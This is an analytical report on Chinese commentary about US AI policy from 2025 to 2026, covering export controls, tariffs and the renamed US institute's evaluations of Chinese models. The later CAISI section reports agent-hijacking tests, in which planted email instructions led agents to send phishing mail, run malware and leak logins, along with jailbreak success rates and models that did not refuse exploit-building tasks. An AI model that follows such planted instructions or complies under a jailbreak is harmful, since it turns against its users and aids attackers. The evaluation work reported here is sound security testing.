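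Just Security argues more broadly that the two governments disagreed loudly while their policies became more alike. Both wanted industry to adopt AI quickly, promoted exports and open models, and treated safety as a legitimate concern that came second to growth. Washington reached this position by downgrading safety, and Beijing by slowly saying more about it. If this is right, China's claim to be the responsible power cannot rest on a greater willingness to slow down for safety.

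### How Chinese writers drew the contrast

Liang Zheng, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University, compared the two plans most directly in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua on 15 August. Liang (2025) counted 20 uses of "global" in the Chinese plan, 16 of "international" and 21 of words such as "cooperation" and "exchange", and took them as proof of the plan's spirit. The count is weaker evidence than Liang supposes, because more than a third of the uses of "global" in the English text are in names such as "Global South" and "Global Digital Compact".

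Liang then turned to the White House plan, published "just three days prior" and "in stark contrast". Liang listed its aims: stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", tightening export controls, getting allies to copy those controls, and countering "specific countries' influence" in international bodies. The White House had written "Chinese influence", and Liang's softer wording makes the complaint sound less like China's own. The list is otherwise accurate, but every item comes from the last of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy and security. Liang left out that part's sections on testing frontier models and on biosecurity, as well as the plan's research programme on interpretability.

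Liang accused Washington of turning AI into an instrument of rivalry and argued that governance "must not become a tool for technological rivalry or geopolitical maneuvering". Liang did not accuse the United States of neglecting safety, which would have been awkward to support from these two documents because the American one contains more on catastrophic risk.

In *A new paradigm*, Liu Dian of Fudan University contrasted the Chinese text with a "Western-dominated AI governance paradigm" and praised it for moving governance from a focus on technology to a focus on development (Liu, 2025). The article does not mention the American plan, and its contrast includes Europe and would have applied equally to the US under Biden. Liu also put alignment with development goals "at the center" of the six principles, although the drafters list it third and give it no special rank.

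On 27 July, the *Global Times* published *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), in which analysts described China as a "responsible major country" that promotes AI for good, fair development and multilateralism. The newspaper wanted to rebut an expert on CNBC who had said that "two camps are now being formed". An unnamed Chinese expert replied that the race was "less a duel of technologies than a contest of visions", to be decided by whose path of development appeals to the rest of the world. The Chinese expert thereby concedes much of the point, because if China and the United States are competing for the world's approval, each is gathering a camp, even if China's is open to everyone.

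The more authoritative sources, officials and the Party's newspaper, described China's virtues without naming the United States as the country that lacked them. Professors and a tabloid made that contrast explicit. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), a commentary on the conference that *People's Daily* published in August, did not mention the United States, and Li had named no country. He Yin wrote about openness, an AI weather-warning system that China had given to Djibouti and Mongolia, and a proposal that "responds to the aspirations of the Global South".

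Some commentators also prepared to blame other countries if the proposal failed. Xu (2025), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, called WAICO a "litmus test" of whether the world was ready for working governance, and said its success would depend "less on China's intentions" than on the willingness of others. A commentary on the website of CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, argued that China had already shown what leadership in AI governance should look like by inviting more than 40 countries and international organisations to Shanghai.

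A year later, the case rested more on China itself than on Washington's plan. Beijing Review published *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026), by Huang Ning and Wang Shuang, on 27 July, after WAICO's founding. Huang and Wang grant that American companies make most of the top ten models, and they estimate that China is about six months behind. But they argue that leading Chinese models get roughly 30 percent more capability from the same training computation, and that China uses AI across its whole economy while the United States favours research, finance and health care. They go on from these "divergent pathways" to describe a "paradigm" of development and governance with Chinese characteristics.

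The first element of their paradigm is a balance between development and security, which they support with a real safety argument. They write that nobody can fully explain the abilities that emerge in AI models, so all progress brings unknowns. The White House had based its interpretability research programme on the same fact. Because both governments accept this premise, it is not evidence that one is more responsible than the other.

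Lan Xue of Tsinghua, who had chaired CnAISDA's launch in Paris, came closest to arguing that American withdrawal had given China an opening. In a *People's Daily* interview from July 2026, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that only China and the United States were at the technological forefront. He declined to comment further on the United States, but saw "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", which "makes China's leadership all the more important". This argument depends on the shift, because it would have been much harder to make in 2023, when the American president had just issued a long order on AI safety.

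### What "responsible" means in these texts

Chinese texts sometimes call a country responsible about AI when they mean it is cautious, such as by testing models, holding back dangerous ones and preparing for disasters. An English-speaking reader will probably assume this meaning, but Chinese texts use the word for other things at least as often.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi Jinping (2026) told delegates at the 2026 conference that, as "a responsible major country", China is always committed to "providing international public goods relating ...". He listed a UN resolution, training plans and WAICO, and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and the weather-warning system for 30 of them. Responsibility here means sharing with other countries. Lan Xue similarly said in the interview that a major country's responsibility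 is to connect its own development with that of the world, and added frankly that Chinese companies would gain business from it.

Responsibility also means state control of risk. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "is always under human control". Governments would run nearly all of these measures, and under the principle of sovereignty, each government decides what counts as a risk within its borders. China's government includes political speech. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* distinguishes the Chinese approach, which aims to balance security with innovation and development, from one that treats governance "solely as a matter of risk control".

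Third, "responsible" means working through the United Nations rather than making rules in a small club. Xi said AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", with no country playing solo. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) called his programme "a coherent alternative to the zero-sum logic" that threatens to divide the AI world. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026), the AI scientist Zeng Yi wrote that the deepest questions about AI required "global collaboration, not unilateral technological dominance".

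Chinese statements also call for preventing catastrophe, and by 2026 they did so more visibly than the 2025 plan had. Xi asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". Lan Xue called loss of control the most concerning kind of risk and said the world must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. But in the same paragraph where Xi demanded human control, he also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept". Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) likewise opposed using national security as "a blanket justification to reject AI cooperation".

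Chinese and American ideas of responsibility conflict over chip controls. An American official who thinks advanced AI could help build weapons may see the controls as responsible policy. In the Chinese texts, the same controls are irresponsible almost by definition, because they deny access and put one country's security above that of others. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is and whether the controls work. But agreeing on the facts wouldn't settle whether a poorer country's claim to the technology outweighs a richer country's fear of its misuse.

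The United States under Biden had also failed the Chinese standard of responsibility, because it restricted chip exports and left China out of its network of safety institutes. China could therefore have made most of its claim to responsibility without Trump. Under Trump, the White House itself used the word "dominance", which made the charge of selfishness easy to prove by quotation, and the US was absent from safety diplomacy, which scholars like Xue could point to.

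### Whether the contrast was for show

The sceptical view is that Beijing staged the contrast that commentators admired, by waiting for the American plan and then releasing its own under a nearly identical name. Webster, who had just returned from Shanghai, thought the timing was "probably a coincidence", but he was less sure about the name. The Chinese government has several other terms for its diplomatic proposals, and he wondered whether officials had expected an American action plan and decided it would be nice to have a Chinese one.

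The Chinese government could have expected an American action plan around 22 July, because Trump's order of 23 January gave his advisers 180 days to produce one. A couple of people also told Webster that the government had taken a larger part than usual in organising the 2025 conference, which industry had mostly led before.

The name is still weak evidence, because China had already published an action plan on AI capacity-building in September 2024. The date of the conference is also weak support for the sceptics, because the Paris summit's closing statement had listed the event as a milestone in February. Webster found the plan's content continuous with long-standing Chinese diplomacy, including solidarity with developing countries and the central role of the UN. The Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong was already arguing in *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance*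 (Cai, 2025) that AI should be a public good and not "a tool for geopolitical competition". Fudan posted the paper on 24 July, one day after the American plan and two days before the Chinese one, too soon for either to have inspired it.

Chinese officials probably didn't write their plan as a reply to the American one, though they may have polished it with that plan in mind. But Liang's commentary emphasized that the two came out three days apart, and a columnist can use that timing even if it was a coincidence. Just Security attributes the more confident tone to Beijing's belief that it "senses a void it can fill" while Washington puts America first. Beijing could see that opportunity and also believe in what it is offering.

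What Chinese officials wrote for one another is a better test of China's sincerity. On 28 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a domestic plan for spreading AI through the economy. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* found only one item on safety risks, at the end. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the plan, said the drafters had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". This makes the careful tone in Shanghai look intended for foreign visitors. But the plan also treats the UN as the main forum for governing AI and promises better access for the Global South, so it supports those parts of the Shanghai message more than the commitment to caution.

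Foreign suspicion of WAICO appeared even in *China Daily*, where Kuhn wrote that the United States and its allies saw it as "a vehicle for China to set the agenda for AI". He thought it naive to imagine that Washington would ever accept a global coordinating centre in China. Webster thought an international effort led by Beijing might discipline Chinese companies a little, and that other countries could limit what American companies did on their territory. But if the danger came from the most advanced models, and the Americans who built them were free to do as they liked, he could not see what leverage China's plan would give anyone over them.

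## Other events that shaped Chinese views in the same months

The Shanghai plan of July 2025 mostly continued earlier Chinese diplomacy, so the American retreat from safety can't have caused all of it. The rest of that year's commentary is also hard to attribute to that retreat alone, because any of several other events could have changed what Chinese writers thought of American motives. A Chinese company released a model that came close to the best American ones, the US government tightened and loosened its chip controls, the two countries fought over tariffs, and Xi Jinping addressed the Party's top leaders on AI.

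| Date | American shift on safety | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1 July 2024 | | UN adopts China's resolution on AI capacity-building |
| 15 January 2025 | | Biden's officials publish the diffusion rule on AI exports |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | |
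| 2 April 2025 | | Trump announces worldwide tariffs |
| 9 April 2025 | | Washington restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| 25 April 2025 | | Politburo holds a study session on AI |
| 13 May 2025 | | Washington drops enforcement of the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Action Plan (23 July) | Washington agrees to let H20 sales resume |
| 30 September 2025 | | Washington publishes the affiliates rule |
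| 30 October 2025 | | China and the US agree a trade truce in Busan |

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so comparing Chinese articles from before and after that day measures the combined effect of both events.

### The bid for a governance role

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Biden signed his safety order twelve days later, and the Bletchley summit opened two days after that. China was thus seeking a role in governing AI while Washington was still promoting safety.

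The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) already contained most of what commentators praised in Shanghai. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and for developers to share the technology as open source. It also calls for richer countries to help poorer ones and for governments to manage riskier systems more strictly. In the same document, China supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

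In the text, China also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The spokesman Guo Jiakun echoed this language sixteen months later, when he answered Vance by objecting to "drawing lines along ideological difference". Li Qiang's warning in Shanghai about monopolies and an exclusive game also closely resembled the 2023 complaint.

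The UN General Assembly's milder resolution of July 2024, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages richer countries to offer training, joint research and "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". It leaves out military AI. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which a Chinese diplomat could quote against export controls, although the resolution does not mention them. The United States co-sponsored it. Bloomberg (2024) called it non-binding and largely symbolic, but *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, praised China's "pivotal role".

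China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and looked forward to more cooperation. But ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that he also strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. Seven months before Vance spoke, a Chinese official was already claiming leadership in AI governance and complaining about American restrictions in the same remarks.

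These texts explain the content of China's claim to responsible governance better than Vance's speech or the Action Plan does, but they can't explain the contrast between China and an absent United States, which was a co-sponsor in 2024. Liang Zheng's comparison of the two action plans and Lan Xue's remark that little could be expected of Washington both depended on the 2025 US shift.

### DeepSeek and Chinese confidence

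R1 best explains why Chinese writers became more confident, since Vance gave them no comparable reason to think better of their own industry. Before 2025, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong had doubted that China could easily overtake the United States, and such pessimism had spread after the first chip controls. In October 2025, Lu and Cai called "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车) the most feasible strategy. Under this strategy, Chinese developers would release open models that anyone can download, instead of trying to match American companies chip for chip. Export controls can't stop people from copying a file as easily as they can stop a shipment of hardware. Lu and Cai thought R1 had proved that the strategy could work and had exposed American containment as short-sighted.

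Chinese writers still read US policy as containment, but this confidence let them say that it was failing. Early in 2025, Lu published a two-page article whose title translates roughly as "America's technological anxiety, seen through the DeepSeek bans". A few years earlier, a Chinese article about chip controls would more likely have focused on China's own anxiety.

The leadership was more guarded. In April, Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher commenting on the meeting alongside other specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, thought DeepSeek's success had not changed the government's strategy. DeepSeek delayed a later model after struggling to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*.

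R1 may also have affected American policy. Lu and Cai count competition from cheap Chinese models among the causes of the shift. If they are right, DeepSeek led Americans to talk more about dominance and also made Chinese writers more confident, so American talk of dominance and Chinese confidence would have risen together even if nobody in China had read Vance's speech. DeepSeek can't explain the repeal of Biden's order, though, because the Republican Party had already attacked the order in its July 2024 platform, as Lu and Cai note.

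### Three chip rules

The diffusion rule, one of the Biden administration's last acts, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. Washington had already restricted exports to China, so the new limits mattered most for a much broader group of countries, as the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* explains. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

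Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told its officials not to enforce the rule. It complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

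Calling the rule rescinded was premature, since Congress's audit office found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The government formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

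On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, in China. Officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). In July the government said sales could resume, and the German broadcaster DW reported that the first licences followed in early August. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said he had first asked for 20% (Fortune, 2025).

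Just Security reports that China responded to the chips' return by alleging that they had tracking and "remote shutdown" features and by discouraging companies from using them. Washington loosened its policy again in January 2026, when it began reviewing applications to sell the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) noted that it was uncertain whether China would want the H200.

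The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions of the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign organisations, to any organisation at least half owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). At Busan in South Korea on 30 October, Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule had applied for about six weeks when the one-year suspension began on 10 November. Washington has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, but the law firm Dechert stresses in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that the rule itself remains unchanged.

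The chip rules are a better explanation than a speech about safety for the general reading of US policy as containment. They did definite harm to Chinese companies, so commentators could object without guessing at anyone's motives. CICIR's May 2025 article on containment responded to the end of the diffusion rule. Lu and Cai cite the affiliates rule, which did not yet exist on 18 September, the date their journal gives for the paper's last revision. They were apparently still adding chip news just before publication.

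The reversals also explain why some Chinese writers thought American policy was divided or open to bargaining. Washington stopped H20 sales in April as a security risk, but by August it was allowing them and taking a share of the revenue, even though the Action Plan called for tighter controls.

But the chip rules can't explain much of the reading that safety was a pretext, since American officials justified them mainly by national security. Chip news should therefore mostly affect the general reading, while Vance's dismissal of safety should affect the pretext reading, which helps to separate the two causes.

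### The tariff conflict

Trump put an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods a week before the Paris summit and announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April. The H20 restriction came a week later, according to the dates in the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. A Chinese article from mid-April that accuses Washington of bullying could therefore be about the tariffs, the chip restriction, or both.

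The tariffs better explain complaints that treat AI as one more case of American unilateralism. They also gave governments in Asia, Africa and Europe a grievance of their own, which probably made them more receptive to China's talk of openness and multilateral rules. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, expected China to keep stressing help for developing countries while the United States was "retreating from its international leadership role", a retreat that went far beyond AI safety.

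The truce, by contrast, made it harder to describe all the controls as parts of a fixed plan, because Washington had traded a chip rule for rare earths. Zhao and Qiu's view that Trump was containing China while seeking stability with it fits this bargaining well. Readers would not have inferred that view from Vance's speech or the Action Plan.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Party's Politburo meets about every six weeks to hear a lecture by an expert and then a speech by Xi. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture, as Wen Gao had in 2018. Xinhua published the official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

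Xi called for self-reliance, Chinese chips and basic software, and the use of AI throughout industry. He then said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He ended by saying AI could be an "international public good" and promised to help the Global South. The account does not mention the United States.

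Specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they noted that the wish for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" dated from the 2018 session, and concluded that Xi had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. Toner was struck by how little had changed, given that the account did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi had acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than ever before.

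Even if Xi only amplified old policy, he probably did more than Vance to make Chinese commentators talk about risk. Chinese officials and state media pick up the leader's wording, and scholars often do too. Three months later Li Qiang repeated Xi's description of AI as an international public good, and the Shanghai plan opened with the same phrase. Singer traced it to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. If Singer is right, the phrase reached Xi from people who were worried about AI, before the American government stopped talking about safety.

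The session may still have been partly a response to Washington. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read Xi's passage on chips as a direct response to American technology controls, including the diffusion rule. He also saw it as a response to a growing sense in Beijing that the United States was racing towards artificial general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage. The controls explain the demand for self-reliance. The fear of an American race is more closely related to the US shift towards dominance, since Trump and Vance had both spoken of staying ahead, but Triolo does not link it to either of them.

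### A before-and-after test

To isolate the effect of the American shift, a researcher would have to follow the same writers and outlets over time. Comparing all Chinese articles from 2024 with all those from 2025 would not be enough, because different people may have been writing each year.

The researcher could start with foreign ministry briefings, the *People's Daily*, the *Global Times* and a group of scholars who wrote about American AI policy both before and after 2025. For each American event, the sample would include everything they published on the subject in the four weeks before and after. The researcher would also need to record when journal papers were submitted, since Lu and Cai submitted their first version before the Action Plan and published after it.

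Two people who did not know the dates would then code each text separately for the general containment reading and the safety-as-pretext reading. A complaint that Washington abuses "national security" would count only towards the general reading.

The chip rules can serve as a comparison for Vance's speech. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of texts making the pretext claim falls from 20% to 12% after the speech, and from 20% to 18% after the H20 restriction, which had little to do with safety. Subtracting the 2-point fall from the 8-point fall leaves 6 percentage points that the speech might explain.

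Of the three main events, Vance's speech is the most useful for judging how the US shift changed Chinese commentary, though R1's release, the first tariff and the Chinese New Year holiday all fell within the preceding four weeks. The repeal of Biden's order coincided with R1's release. The Action Plan came out shortly after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales and three days before the Shanghai conference.

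A bigger difficulty is that so few Chinese writers made the pretext charge in print before 2025. If 2 articles in 100 made it before the speech and none in 100 did afterwards, the drop could be chance, because a sample of 100 would contain no such article about 13% of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 2% (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). To rule that out, the researcher would need many hundreds of articles, and there may not be that many.

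Five official statements already discussed allow a very rough version of the test. Complaints about obstruction or restrictions appear in the 2023 initiative, Fu Cong's remarks in 2024, Guo's reply to Vance and Li's speech in Shanghai, but not in Xinhua's account of the Politburo session. None of the five, as published or reported, contains an accusation that anyone is using AI safety as a pretext. The official position did not change across this small sample, but that is weak evidence about the views of scholars or newspapers.

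Published comparisons approximate parts of this design. The DigiChina contributors compared Xinhua's accounts of the 2018 and 2025 sessions, which keeps the outlet and the occasion the same. But the sessions were about six and a half years apart, and the accounts concern the Party's view of AI, not its view of American motives. Pan Yuxiang studied the wording of American policy, and AI Frontiers classified Chinese sources by whether they took a position on Western essays. Lu Chuanying's early article on DeepSeek and the October paper would make a good pair for the Action Plan, because one was published before it and the other after. A researcher would have to add something Lu wrote in 2024 to cover the repeal of Biden's order as well.

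## What the renamed US institute did, and how China answered

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name and, in the same short statement, told it to examine AI systems made by America's adversaries. The announcement was narrower than Vance's speech or the Action Plan, which covered so much that a Chinese writer could respond to either without thinking about safety. It was also more likely than any other American act to provoke the charge that safety testing is a weapon against China.

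### The new mandate

Five days before the new name was announced, the Commerce Department apparently planned to keep "safety" in it, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, "safety" appears only as part of the old name.

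Three of the six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI mostly continue the institute's earlier work. CAISI was to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. It was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" probably leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet shown, such as loss of control. The third task was to work out testing methods with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services.

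The other three tasks concern foreign governments and AI systems. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and track the spread of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". It was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider in). It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described this international role as new. The institute had also worked abroad under Biden, but with allied governments on shared rules.

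The phrase about standards fits the earlier Chinese belief that Western institutes meant to write everyone's tests. But Lutnick named no country, and the phrase would apply to European standards as much as Chinese ones. His complaint about foreign regulation also sounds like Vance's complaint about Europe. Seven weeks later, the Action Plan explicitly called for testing Chinese models.

In his explanation, Lutnick complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Chinese foreign ministry had made a similar complaint four months earlier, when it accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". But Lutnick was defending companies that had faced American rules, and he kept national security as the reason for CAISI's own tests.

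Some Americans also thought the new name mattered. In an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

### What the body is called now

At the end of May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported that NIST made the change because the group had expanded its goals to include AI innovation and adoption and needed to serve the Action Plan better. The international network of safety institutes had already dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

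CAISI then changed its name again. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks with "AI" changed to "SI". The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the order gives the new term the same scope as the legal definition of the old one, so the center's subject did not change.

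CAISSI is therefore the current official name, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, uses it. The old name survives because the order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not require agencies to change historical documents. Even the CAISSI page still lists a "CAISI Assessment" among its news. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies had also been slow to follow the order. The center published all the assessments described below under the name CAISI.

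### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

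The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on the updated R1, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's usual refusal. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

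On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It concluded that the security flaws and the censorship could endanger developers, consumers and American national security.

In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter of 1 August, senators had asked Lutnick to look for backdoors, data sent to China, and cases in which Chinese models passed Americans' data to the Chinese military. None of the key findings concerns any of these. Lutnick nevertheless presented the results as a national victory, saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a warning about using DeepSeek's models as agents, but not about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested only one foreign company's models.

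### Later assessments

| Chinese model and date of publication | American models compared | Capability | Security and safeguards | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind, most of all in software and cyber tasks | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times as many misleading Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, still behind | Not reported | Heavy in Chinese, light in English |
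| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unnamed | Well behind in cyber tasks, the only ones tested | Did not block cyberattack work | Not reported |

CAISI's most detailed result on censorship concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that, on a set of test questions, the model's answers agreed with Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's updated R1. The rate was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so a foreign business using the model in English would encounter much less censorship than a user in China. CAISI also reported that Kimi scored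 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%.

The best-known number comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which estimates that the model lags the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI borrowed the method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

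GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The lag in months comes from matching V4 Pro to the American model it most resembles, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The score depends on which tasks are chosen. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing the results, and two of its nine benchmarks used questions the developers could not have trained on. Both are good precautions. The German technology site The Decoder still thought CAISI probably had a political agenda. Its article *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's chart, in which the gap appears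 to widen, with an independent index in which the gap stays about the same. In its text, though, NIST says only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, and doesn't claim that the gap is widening.

CAISI also reversed its earlier finding on price. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It was still well behind the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

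GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks against it, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without saying why. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

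On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access.

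### The end of the censorship results

None of the three assessments from 2026 includes censorship results, although the Action Plan had asked for such tests. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick about this in a letter on 13 August 2026. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing censorship results and had been blocked from publishing some assessments at all. He also complained about the turnover of directors. Collin Burns lost the job in April after four days, and Chris Fall left in July after three months.

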